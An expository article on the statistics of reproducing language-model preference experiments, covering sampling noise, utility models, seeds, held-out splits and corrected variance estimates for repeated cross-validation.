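# Reproducibility of language-model preference experiments across seeds, data splits and providers

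## What a forced-choice preference experiment measures and where chance enters

A forced-choice preference experiment measures which things a language model tends to pick over others. A researcher shows the model two options and asks which one it prefers, and the prompt allows only two replies, usually "A" or "B". After thousands of these questions, the researcher turns the picks into a ranking of the options or a number for each, and may then compare one model's numbers with another's. The method appeals to researchers partly because developers train chat models to hedge when asked outright for their opinions. Jee and Shaw (2026) point out in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* that a bare choice between two letters leaves little room for hedging.

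*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Whether anyone should believe a figure like that depends first on whether repeating the experiment gives a similar result. This is hard to determine because the model's replies are partly random, and setting up the experiment also involves random decisions.

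### The Utility Engineering protocol

The protocol of Mazeika and colleagues is a useful example because several later studies copy it with small changes. They assembled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, which they call outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models this way.

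Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965 of them, about 7%. The first batch is random, with every outcome appearing in two pairs. They fit provisional utilities to the answers, then look for new pairs whose two utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. They ask about up to 500 of these pairs, refit the utilities, and repeat. Comparing a close pair, such as a horse and a kayak, might reveal something about a model's preferences, whereas asking whether it prefers a horse to an asteroid impact reveals almost nothing.

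The language model answers each pair 20 times, ten with one outcome listed first and ten with the order reversed. Showing both orders, called counterbalancing, averages out any bias toward the first position or the letter "A". An outcome's choice rate for a pair is the share of the 20 answers in which the model picks it, so 15 picks give a rate of 0.75. A statistical model then assigns each outcome a number, called its fitted utility, so that differences between these numbers predict the choice rates.

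Finally, the researchers test the fitted utilities on randomly drawn pairs that they kept out of the fit. The held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the utilities predict the majority choice. For GPT-4o, it was 92.0%.

To get a baseline for that figure, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a fake model that answered "A" or "B" by coin flip. Its held-out accuracy was 50.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Its "average confidence", meaning the average share of answers that went to whichever option was ahead, was 58.7%, against 90.3% for GPT-4o. The coin's average confidence is above 50% because 20 fair flips rarely split ten and ten. On average the count misses ten by about 1.76, which puts the leading side at 58.8%. Chance alone therefore produces the appearance of a mild preference on nearly every pair. The held-out check detects this because the apparent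 preferences do not carry over to new pairs.

### How a single answer comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into next-token probabilities, and the temperature $T$ is a setting inside that formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

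Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers "A" with probability 0.88 at temperature 0.5, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2. Temperature zero is the limiting case, in which the software always takes the most probable token and makes no random draw.

At temperature zero, an answer shows only which letter has the higher probability. Repeated answers at temperature 1, which Mazeika and colleagues used for most of their experiments, show roughly how much higher. They also found that the fitted utilities hardly changed with temperature and changed somewhat more with the number of answers. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used preference tests to see how much damage a kind of fine-tuning does. They avoided sampling by reading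 the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, which works only where the software exposes them.

When answers are sampled, the choice rate is an estimate. Its standard error is the typical distance between that estimate and the rate that endless repetition would give. For $n$ independent answers with true rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a true rate of 0.73 and 20 answers, it is about 0.10, so one set of 20 might give a rate of 0.65 and the next 0.80 even though nothing has changed.

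### From choice rates to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, whose idea Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, traces to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. The utility of an outcome is not a fixed number here. It is a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each comparison goes to whichever outcome has the higher draw. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_x - \mu_y$ and variance $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. Outcome $x$ wins when the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

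$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a utility gap of 1 and both variances equal to 1, this is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.76.

The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Jee and Shaw use. Each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and it wins in proportion to its share of the two strengths. Writing $\lambda$ for the logarithm of the strength, which plays the part of the utility:

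$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{\pi_x}{\pi_x + \pi_y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_x - \lambda_y)}}$$

If two options' Bradley–Terry strengths differ by 1, the stronger one is chosen with probability of about 0.73. The same curve gives the probabilities for two logits at temperature 1, and chess ratings use it too. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It converts its Bradley–Terry strengths to the chess scale, on which a gap of 1 becomes about 174 Elo points.

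The two answers, 0.76 and 0.73, are compatible because they come from different scales. A Bradley–Terry fit would need a gap of about 1.15 to give 0.76. Even within the Thurstonian model, adding 5 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every mean and every standard deviation (the square root of the variance) together. Two runs can therefore produce different utilities that predict the same choices. Researchers must set the scale by convention; Nutter and colleagues, for example, fix every variance at 1. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how variable the picks are, not how uncertain the estimate is. Collecting a million answers would shrink the standard error of $\mu$ towards zero but leave $\sigma^2$ unchanged.

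What the fitted score means depends on the question the model was asked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) includes a set of moral dilemmas in which the model picks the person to sacrifice, so a high score there means the model protects that person less. The paper also argues that several orderings predict a model's choices better than one does. If so, a single utility scale is a simplification, and a good fit means the simplification is good enough to use.

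### Where chance enters

Chance enters before the model answers anything, through the choice of items. Another list of 500 outcomes compiled with the same aims would give different averages. Jee and Shaw make this step explicit. They chose 160 of their 200 films by stratified sampling, drawing within quotas for language and era.

The choice of pairs is also random. In adaptive designs, the first batch is drawn at random, and later batches depend on provisional utilities estimated from the answers so far. A few chance "A" answers early on can therefore change which pairs the model sees later, and two runs of the same protocol do not use the same set of questions. Jee and Shaw acknowledge this risk in their own design, where films that do well early collect more comparisons. Autenrieth removed the problem by asking GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each, which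 took 102,960 requests. The number of requests grows with the square of the number of items, so 500 outcomes with 20 answers per pair would take about 2.5 million requests per model.

Mazeika and colleagues balance option order exactly, presenting each pair ten times in each order. A model that always returns the same letter regardless of which option it labels, a behaviour called position-lock, therefore has a choice rate of exactly 0.5. Jee and Shaw instead randomise the order for every question. This evens out over a whole run, but a pair that comes up only once is shown in only one order, so any position bias fully affects its result.

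When the model answers at any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random. For a one-letter reply, only one draw matters. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard asks for a brief reason before the pick and takes one reply for each order of the options. If the software samples those replies, it also draws every word of the reason at random, and an early word can influence the pick.

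Even without a random draw, the probabilities can vary slightly between runs, because computers round numbers when adding them and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Many companies, called providers, run the same openly available model for customers, and they may differ in hardware, numerical precision or inference engine (the software that runs the trained model). A request that reaches another provider may therefore in effect reach a slightly different model.

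After collecting the answers, the researcher splits the comparisons into a fitting set and a held-out set. A different split of the same answers gives a different held-out accuracy. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a LessWrong post, measures this variation by fitting 50 Bradley–Terry models to random splits, each holding out a tenth of the data, and computing a confidence interval from the 50 accuracies.

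Fitting a Bradley–Terry model adds little randomness. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed picks as a function of the strengths, has a single peak, so any sound procedure reaches the same estimates. Items that win or lose every comparison are an exception because their strengths have no finite estimate; Jee and Shaw prevent this by adding a small fraction of a win to the counts. For a Thurstonian model with a free variance for every outcome, the likelihood is not guaranteed to have a single peak, so the starting point of the search could affect the estimates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted such a model, estimating 1,000 parameters from 8,965 pairs.

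The last random step is the bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around an estimate. The researcher draws a new data set from the old one, with repeats allowed, and refits the model. After doing this many times, the researcher uses the spread of the results to approximate the spread across fresh experiments. Nutter and colleagues used 1,000 resamples of their items, enough that the resampling itself adds little random variation. The variation that resampling doesn't capture is a bigger concern. They say their intervals treat the adaptively chosen comparisons as fixed, do not measure variation from training, and do not correct for order effects. A bootstrap interval can therefore be narrow because it leaves out most of the random variation in the experiment.

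### What "seed" refers to

A computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed in the same software produces the same sequence. Random draws occur at many points in the experiment, so researchers who report fixing the seed need to specify which draws it controlled.

| Seed | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection seed | The first batch of pairs and the random picks among later candidates | Later batches, because they depend on the answers |
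| Order seed | Which option stands first in each question | The answers |
| Split seed | Which comparisons or items go into the fit and which stay out | The answers, if someone collects them again |
| Sampling seed | The random draws behind each token | The probabilities behind the draws, if the software or the provider changes |
| Training seed | Initialisation and data order when someone trains or fine-tunes the model | Everything in the experiment that follows |
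| Bootstrap seed | Which items or comparisons each resample contains | The data from which the resamples come |

One paper can use both training seeds and sampling seeds. Nutter and colleagues retrained one of their models under three training seeds, producing three separate models. Elsewhere they list a seed of 42 among the settings for generating replies, which affects only how a finished model samples its words. If a summary of the paper just said "seed", a reader could not tell which kind was meant. Changing the training seed tests whether the finding holds across models trained by the same method, while changing the sampling seed tests whether it holds when the same model is questioned again.

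Researchers fix a seed so that a colleague can repeat a run, which is one complete execution of the experiment from first prompt to final estimate. They also vary the seed across runs to see how much the result depends on chance, since a run with every seed fixed may be repeatable and still produce an unrepresentative result by chance.

### Four levels of reproducibility

A preference experiment can be reproduced by four standards. The strictest requires the same text, character for character. A weaker one requires the same choice, "A" or "B", for a given question. The third requires the same estimate, meaning choice rates, utilities or an accuracy that agree within a stated margin. The last requires the same conclusion about two models, for instance that one favours some kind of option more strongly than the other.

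Jee and Shaw come closest to testing the choice and the estimate separately. They set a pass mark for each check before the analysis. For the choice, they gave each model the same film pairs ten times at temperature zero and required that, on average, at least 95% of the answers match the majority. This threshold suggests that they expected some variation even at temperature zero. For the estimate, they ran the experiment five times with 4,000 comparisons each and required an average rank correlation above 0.80 between the five rankings, where 1 means identical order. They report high correlations for all eight models. They also varied the wording of the question and found that the rankings for "which do you prefer" and "which would you recommend to a general audience" differed.

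Replies with identical text contain the same choice, but when replies contain more than a letter, their text can differ even if the choice is the same. Two replies on the dashboard could give different reasons for the same choice without changing the ranking.

Individual choices can differ between runs even when the estimated choice rate is reproducible. In the worked example above, the pair has a true choice rate of 0.76. Two independent answers to it agree with probability $0.76^2 + 0.24^2$, or about 0.64, so the second answer contradicts the first more than a third of the time. With enough answers, two runs will still both estimate the rate at close to 0.76. Disagreement between single answers is expected, and the experiment uses it to measure how strong the preference is.

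Estimates can also change when the model's answers do not. If a second run starts from a different selection seed, it uses different pairs, so the fitted utilities and held-out accuracy will differ somewhat even if the model answers every repeated question the same way. Repeated choices guarantee the same estimate only if the pairs, presentation orders, data split and fitting procedure are also the same.

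Whether variation between runs changes a conclusion depends on the size of the gap being measured. When Nutter and colleagues retrained under three seeds, the advantage of their training method over the usual one, on a test of whether a model distinguishes real things from made-up ones, ranged from 37 to 44 percentage points. The estimate changed, but their method still did better under every seed. In the film study, GPT-5.4 chose critically acclaimed films over purely commercial ones in 87.8% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 70.3%, so each figure could move by several points and the larger model would still be ahead. The gap was much smaller when films with both kinds of success were compared with films that had only critical acclaim. GPT-5.4 chose the films with both in 52.7% of comparisons and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48.2%. Shifts of two and a half points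 in opposite directions would reverse that order, and a rank correlation above 0.80 between runs does not rule out such shifts.

Comparisons between models have a further weakness. The prompts of Mazeika and colleagues do not specify the initial state of the world, so each model may assume a different one. They give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured, which would place little value on the news "cancer has been cured". They saw little sign of such distortion in practice, but they say that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. A difference between two models could therefore appear in every run because they assume different things about the world, even if they have the same preferences.

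## Splitting comparisons into fitting and held-out sets

A statistical model with enough free parameters can fit almost any set of answers, including random ones. Suppose coin tosses determine the answers to the first batch of questions in the protocol of Mazeika and colleagues, where each of the 500 outcomes appears in two pairs. The pairs form closed loops of outcomes, and some ranking agrees with every answer in a loop unless the answers all run the same way around it, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For a loop of ten outcomes, the chance of that is 1 in 512. The fitted utilities would therefore reproduce nearly all of the random answers, and only testing them on held-out comparisons would show that they don't reflect real preferences.

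Held-out accuracy tests the order of the utilities but not the distances between them. A correct prediction counts the same whether the majority choice won 11 answers out of 20 or all 20. The distances matter a great deal for claims like the ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

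If two goods have the same $a$, the rate at which one trades for the other is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A rate of 10 corresponds to a gap of $2.3a$ between the two values of $b$. If the gap were $2.8a$ in a second run, the rate would be about 16, but held-out accuracy might hardly change.

### Splitting by answer, by pair or by item

The simplest split holds out a random sample of individual answers. With 20 answers per pair and a tenth held out, practically every held-out answer comes from a pair that also has answers in the fitting set. The test then mostly measures whether the model gives consistent answers to the same comparison, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the utilities predict new comparisons.

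This split also leaks information when the two orders of one pair fall on different sides. A model with no ranking might still make an arbitrary choice for each pair and stick to it whichever option comes first. Three outcomes make three pairs and eight equally likely patterns of choice, six of which are consistent with a ranking. If the researcher fits utilities to one order of each pair and tests them on the reversed order, accuracy is 100% for those six patterns. The leak shrinks as the number of comparisons per outcome grows. With 500 outcomes and 8,965 pairs, accuracy on reversed copies of fitted pairs would be about 60% by a rough linear calculation, instead of the 50% expected without the leak.

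Position-lock distorts the result in the other direction. A model that answers "A" in both orders picks a different outcome each time, so its held-out answer contradicts the one used for fitting.

Splitting by unordered pair removes both problems. All answers about a kayak and a horse, in either order, go into the same set. Held-out accuracy then measures whether the model's choice between the two can be predicted from its choices between each of them and other outcomes. The researcher can also average the two orders before scoring, which markedly raised held-out accuracy for many models in experiments by Mazeika and colleagues. If the model gives just one answer per order and the two disagree, the pair has no majority choice, and the researcher needs to state a rule for scoring it.

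The strictest split holds out whole items. The usual utility models cannot generalize to unseen items, because each item has its own free parameter, which only comparisons with that item constrain. But if choices follow a strict ranking, guessing that every unseen item is average correctly predicts 75% of the pairs that match a known item with an unseen one, without using any information about the unseen item. This is because known items in the top half beat a randomly drawn item three times in four on average, and those in the bottom half lose three times in four. For pairs of two unseen items, the guess is right 50% of the time.

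Doing better requires features, which are measurable properties that old and new items share. The logarithmic curve uses quantity as a feature. Once fitted to the utilities of 1, 10 and 100 lives, it also gives a utility for 50. A more general option uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as free utilities did. Because the weights are the same for every outcome, a probe can also score an outcome that appeared in no comparisons.

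A researcher who fine-tunes a language model on preference data should also check whether the test set holds out questions or outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, using 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, split 80–20 into training and test questions. Each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, so a random division would leave practically every outcome in both sets. Test accuracy on such a split measures how well the model handles new combinations of outcomes that appeared in training.

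### A study with one fixed split

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, split comparisons by unordered pair in a study testing whether a language model does better work when the reward is something it prefers. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people of various countries, and political policies. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its own ranking.

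Other language models judged the pieces without seeing the promise. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), while the piece written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8%. A meaningless ranking of outcomes would also give a result of about 50% for the preferred outcome, so Zhou and Ackerman used a ranking only if its held-out accuracy was at least 0.85.

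Each domain had between 136 and 168 outcomes. The held-out set was 5% of all unordered pairs of outcomes, drawn with split seed 42, or 459 to 701 pairs per domain. The fitting pairs were chosen adaptively from the other 95%, and each was shown in both orders at temperature zero. An answer that the software could not read counted as half a vote for each option. All 28 combinations of model and domain passed the threshold, with accuracies from 0.889 to 1.000 and a mean of 0.944.

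Part of that accuracy probably comes from easy questions. The outcomes about religions range from one life saved to a thousand, and the fitted utilities almost always rise with the number. Within a religion, species or country, the rank correlation between number and utility averaged 0.9998. Many held-out pairs may therefore only test whether a model prefers saving more lives to saving fewer. Mean accuracy was 0.986 for religions and 0.921 for policies, which involve no such numbers.

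The study uses a single split seed, so it reports one accuracy per combination and does not measure how much that accuracy would change under another seed. The fitted utilities could also change, because another seed would remove a different 5% of pairs from the pool available for fitting.

### The error of one accuracy figure

A first estimate of the movement comes from treating each held-out pair as an independent trial. The accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs then has the same standard error as a choice rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90% on 500 pairs, this is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/500}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose a second model scores 92% on a separate sample of 500 pairs, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

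$$\sqrt{1.34^2 + 1.21^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The 2-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. If both models' utilities were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 27% of the time.

Testing both models on the same pairs can make the comparison more precise. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that one model's utilities predict correctly and the other's do not. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 82 of the 500 pairs are of this kind, split 46 to 36, and the 2-point gap is again 1.1 standard errors. If the same pairs are hard for both models, the split might be 15 to 5, and the same gap is 2.2 standard errors. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, so a researcher who wants them to compare models should publish the prediction for each pair.

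The simple formula supports how Zhou and Ackerman used their threshold. Their lowest accuracy, 0.889 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B on policies, has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 459 pairs. That is 2.7 standard errors above the 0.85 threshold, so both models would probably have passed with another seed. The same data give much weaker support for ranking the models. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.919 on policies, 3 points more than DeepSeek V3.2, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors when the two figures are treated as separate samples.

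Even these errors are too small for most purposes because the held-out pairs share items. If a researcher draws 500 pairs from 150 outcomes, each outcome appears in six or seven pairs on average, so a fit that places the kayak too high will tend to miss several kayak pairs at once. The simple formula is right only for estimating how the same fitted utilities would score on another 500 random pairs of the same outcomes. But a researcher usually wants the accuracy to hold for a fresh fit or another list of outcomes, and when the fit or list changes, misses on pairs that share an outcome tend to appear or disappear together.

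Even mild clumping can have a large effect. Each of the 500 pairs shares an outcome with about 11 others. If the misses on two such pairs have a correlation of $r$, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + 11r$. A correlation of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, would roughly double the variance and raise the standard error from 1.3 to about 2.0 points. The gap between 90% and 92% would then be less than 0.8 standard errors.

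### The dispute over standard and random splits

Researchers in natural language processing argued about relying on a single data split years before anyone fitted utilities to chatbots. A standard task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For nearly two decades, researchers compared taggers on one fixed division of *Wall Street Journal* text. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) reran six taggers on that division and then on 20 random ones.

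On the standard split, the Stanford tagger labelled 97.35% of words correctly and LAPOS, a rival tagger, labelled 97.22% correctly. With almost 130,000 words in the test set, this difference was significant under McNemar's test. On 20 random splits, the difference was significant once, and the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS twice. On a re-annotated version of the text, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better, and it did worse on 14 of the 20 splits. Larger differences were more consistent, and Flair, the newest tagger, was significantly better than its nearest rival on every random split of both versions.

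Gorman and Bedrick blamed publication bias. Few papers get published unless they report an improvement on the standard split, so over the years a field can adapt its systems to the quirks of one test set. They proposed comparing systems on many random splits, with a stricter significance threshold for each test.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits are also too optimistic. Gorman and Bedrick had noticed slightly higher accuracies on random splits, and suggested that this was because words cluster within articles. On the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article but only once in the test set. A random split by sentence spreads such an article over both sets, so the tagger has already seen its vocabulary. Søgaard and colleagues also tested deliberately hard splits, such as training on short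 sentences and testing on long ones. Even on the hardest splits, taggers and other systems often made fewer errors than they did on newly collected text of the same kind.

Randomly splitting preference data by pair gives an optimistic estimate of how well the fitted utilities predict new comparisons, because both sets share the same outcomes and wording, and the answers usually come from one session with the model. A harder test could fit the utilities to comparisons within categories, such as money against money, plus a few between categories, and then hold out the remaining comparisons between categories, such as money against lives. If preference data behave like text data in this respect, even this split would give higher accuracy than testing on a new list of outcomes or a new run.

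Szymański and Gorman (2020) later proposed comparing systems by repeatedly splitting several data sets and estimating the probability that one system outperforms another and the probability that the two are equivalent for practical purposes. Using a second data set provides information that further splits of the first cannot.

### Why re-splits are not independent runs

Once the answers are collected, re-splitting them takes very little compute, so a researcher can easily produce a thousand accuracies. Dividing their standard deviation $s$ by $\sqrt{1000}$ would give a standard error that is too small, because the formula assumes independent experiments. With 5% held out, any two fitting sets share about 95% of their pairs, and all the splits use the same answers. If the model happened to give unusually consistent answers that day, that would affect every split, and the spread between splits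 would not show it.

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out what this does to the variance. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the accuracy from one split over fresh data sets, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the accuracies from two splits of the same data. For $J$ splits,

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad E[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

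The part of the variance that all splits share, $\rho\sigma^2$, never averages out, and it is missing from $s^2$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that turns $s^2$ into the variance of the mean, $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$. One data set doesn't reveal $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with the held-out share of the data, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. The result is

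$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) \approx \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

With 10 splits and 5% held out, the factor is $0.1 + 5/95 = 0.153$. The standard error is therefore $0.39s$, where the uncorrected formula gives $0.32s$. The difference grows with the number of splits:

| Number of splits | Uncorrected | 5% held out | 10% held out | 20% held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
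| 10 | $0.32s$ | $0.39s$ | $0.46s$ | $0.59s$ |
| 50 | $0.14s$ | $0.27s$ | $0.36s$ | $0.52s$ |
| 1,000 | $0.03s$ | $0.23s$ | $0.33s$ | $0.50s$ |

$s$ is larger when fewer pairs are held out, so the columns don't show that a small held-out set is better. With very many splits, the larger $s$ nearly cancels the smaller correction, and the corrected standard error approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{train}}}$, roughly the error of testing once on every comparison in the data set. Further re-splitting cannot reduce it below that. The LessWrong post on value rankings used 50 fits with a tenth of the data held out each time, which makes the corrected error about two and a half times the uncorrected one. Jee and Shaw's film study used five-fold cross-validation, so the 20% column has the relevant ratio for studies like theirs.

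A correction of this size can make a statistically significant difference nonsignificant. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, works through a comparison of two algorithms using 50 differences from repeated ten-fold splits, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The mean is 4.4 standard errors from zero without the correction and 1.73 with it. The corrected p-value is 0.091, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The guide adds that the correction "does not create independent data".

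### Where preference data strain the correction

Nadeau and Bengio assume that the examples are independent. To get their value for $\rho$, they also assume that the error on a test example depends only on the example and the size of the training set. They tested the method by simulation, drawing 500 small data sets from a large collection of images of letters and comparing two classifiers on them. When no difference existed, the uncorrected test found one far more often than its nominal 10% of the time. The corrected test did so about 10% of the time or slightly less.

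The second assumption is reasonable for a method whose fit hardly changes from one training set to the next. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, calculated how large a single test set would have to be to reduce test-set noise as much as repeated splitting does. With a fifth of the data held out, the approximation implies at most five times the original size. Ridge regression, a stable method, reached 4.8 times after 200 splits. A less stable method based on random features reached 15 times, so the approximation greatly underestimated the benefit of repeated splitting for that method.

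Fitting utilities to dozens of comparisons per outcome should behave more like ridge regression. Eve and colleagues point out that retraining a deterministic method, such as a Bradley–Terry fit, on a fixed split gives the same result every time.

If the fit does vary, its variation can push the error in the other direction, because the fitting sets overlap far more than the held-out sets do. *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for estimating treatment effects, deals with this by estimating $\rho$ from two parts. One is the share of the variance due to the choice of test data, weighted by the overlap of the test sets. The other is the remaining share, weighted by the overlap of the training sets. In a preference experiment with 5% held out, the overlaps are about 0.05 and 0.95. If nine tenths of the variance came from the choice of held-out pairs, then

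$$\rho = 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

and the standard error for 10 splits would be $0.51s$, well above the $0.39s$ of the standard correction. The method errs on the side of caution, but the example shows how little variation in the fit it takes to matter.

Pairs that share an item violate the assumption that examples are independent. The correction accounts for the same pair appearing in several held-out sets, but not for two different pairs containing the same item, such as the kayak.

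In the ratio $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, $n_{\text{train}}$ should be the number of pairs used in the fit. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of all possible pairs, but fitted only the pairs that the adaptive procedure had selected from the rest. The median fitting set had about 9,100 answers, or at most 4,550 pairs, since each pair was shown in both orders. If someone pooled these with the roughly 600 held-out pairs and re-split them into sets of the same sizes, the ratio would be 0.13, rather than the 0.053 implied by a 5% holdout. Ten splits would then give an error of $0.48s$.

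Finally, a corrected variance is useful for a significance test only if the averages roughly follow a bell curve. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) examines a case where they may not, again in treatment effects. In its simplest case, the Nadeau–Bengio correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many, and no correction to the variance makes the distribution normal. Accuracies near 100% pose a similar problem in preference experiments because they have little room to vary upward. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, for example, MiMo V2.5 Pro's utilities predicted every held-out religion pair correctly.

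*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) applies the corrected test to predictions from brain scans. According to its notes on statistics, repeating the splits adds almost nothing under the correction, whereas the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of people scanned. In a preference experiment, the equivalent of scanning more people is adding outcomes and collecting new comparisons.

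### Adaptive pairs and favourable seeds

Adaptive selection gives a better fit for the same number of questions; Mazeika and colleagues report that it achieved higher accuracy than random selection. But if the researcher collects all the answers before splitting them, the held-out set consists largely of close pairs. With a utility gap of 0.1 and both variances equal to 1, even perfectly known utilities would predict a single sampled answer only 53% of the time, compared with 92% for a gap of 2. The procedure also picks different pairs for each model, so one model may score lower only because its held-out set contains more close pairs.

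Splitting late also causes a subtler leak, because the answers to pairs that later end up in the held-out set have already influenced which other pairs the procedure selected. Zhou and Ackerman avoided both problems by fixing the held-out pairs first. However, a random held-out set contains many lopsided comparisons, so an accuracy of 94% is weak evidence of how well the utilities predict close ones.

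In an optional last step of the protocol of Mazeika and colleagues, the researcher fills in unasked pairs with the fitted utility model's own confident predictions and then refits. The held-out set must exclude these pairs, because testing the utilities against the model's own predictions would inflate their measured accuracy.

Researchers can also choose the split seed that gives the most flattering result. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% and someone tries ten seeds with 500 held-out pairs each. On average, the best of the ten results will be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the paper would report roughly 92%. Selection alone would then produce the same 2-point gap as in the earlier comparison between two models. There is no sign of this in Zhou and Ackerman's study, which uses 42, a seed programmers often choose by habit.

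Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, found risky uses of training seeds in 48 of 85 papers on language processing. Half of the 48 relied on a single fixed seed, and the other half compared systems by varying only the seed. Bethard recommends tuning the training seed like any other setting, since some seeds produce better models. This advice doesn't apply to split seeds, because a lucky split only makes the test easier. Researchers can remove the temptation to pick a lucky split by naming the split seeds before collecting any answers and reporting the accuracy for all of them. Publishing the raw answers as well lets readers try other split seeds without querying the model again.

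## Repeating the question and repeating the whole experiment

To measure how much a model's answers vary, a researcher has to ask the same question again or run the whole experiment again, because re-splitting the data reuses the answers already collected.

### The noise in one choice rate

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak with probability $p$, and each answer is independent of the others. Score an answer 1 for the horse and 0 for the kayak. The average score is $p$, and because 1 and 0 are their own squares, the variance of one score is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of horse picks in $K$ answers has variance $Kp(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $K$ to get the choice rate divides the variance by $K^2$, and taking the square root gives the familiar standard error:

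$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.16 for 10 answers, 0.08 for 40 and 0.05 for 100. Halving it takes four times as many answers, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,500.

Errors of this size matter most for mild preferences. If the true rate is 0.6 and the researcher collects ten answers, the horse gets a majority only 63% of the time. The count is tied 20% of the time, and the kayak is ahead 17% of the time. The preferred option therefore fails to get a majority in about 37% of cases. This falls to 24% with the 20 answers per pair that Mazeika and colleagues collect, 13% with 40 answers, and 3% with 100. Even ten identical answers out of ten do not rule out a weaker preference, because a model with a true rate of 0.74 gives them about 5% of the time.

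Real questions differ a lot in how noisy they are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models decide which of two replies to a question was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, but the disagreement was concentrated in some of the questions. Roughly a third of the questions had none, while for 28% of them more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. As a result, it took eleven answers on average to match the 50-answer verdict with 95% probability, and fifteen for the least stable questions. If every question had the average rate of disagreement, a majority of three answers would match that verdict about 95% of the time.

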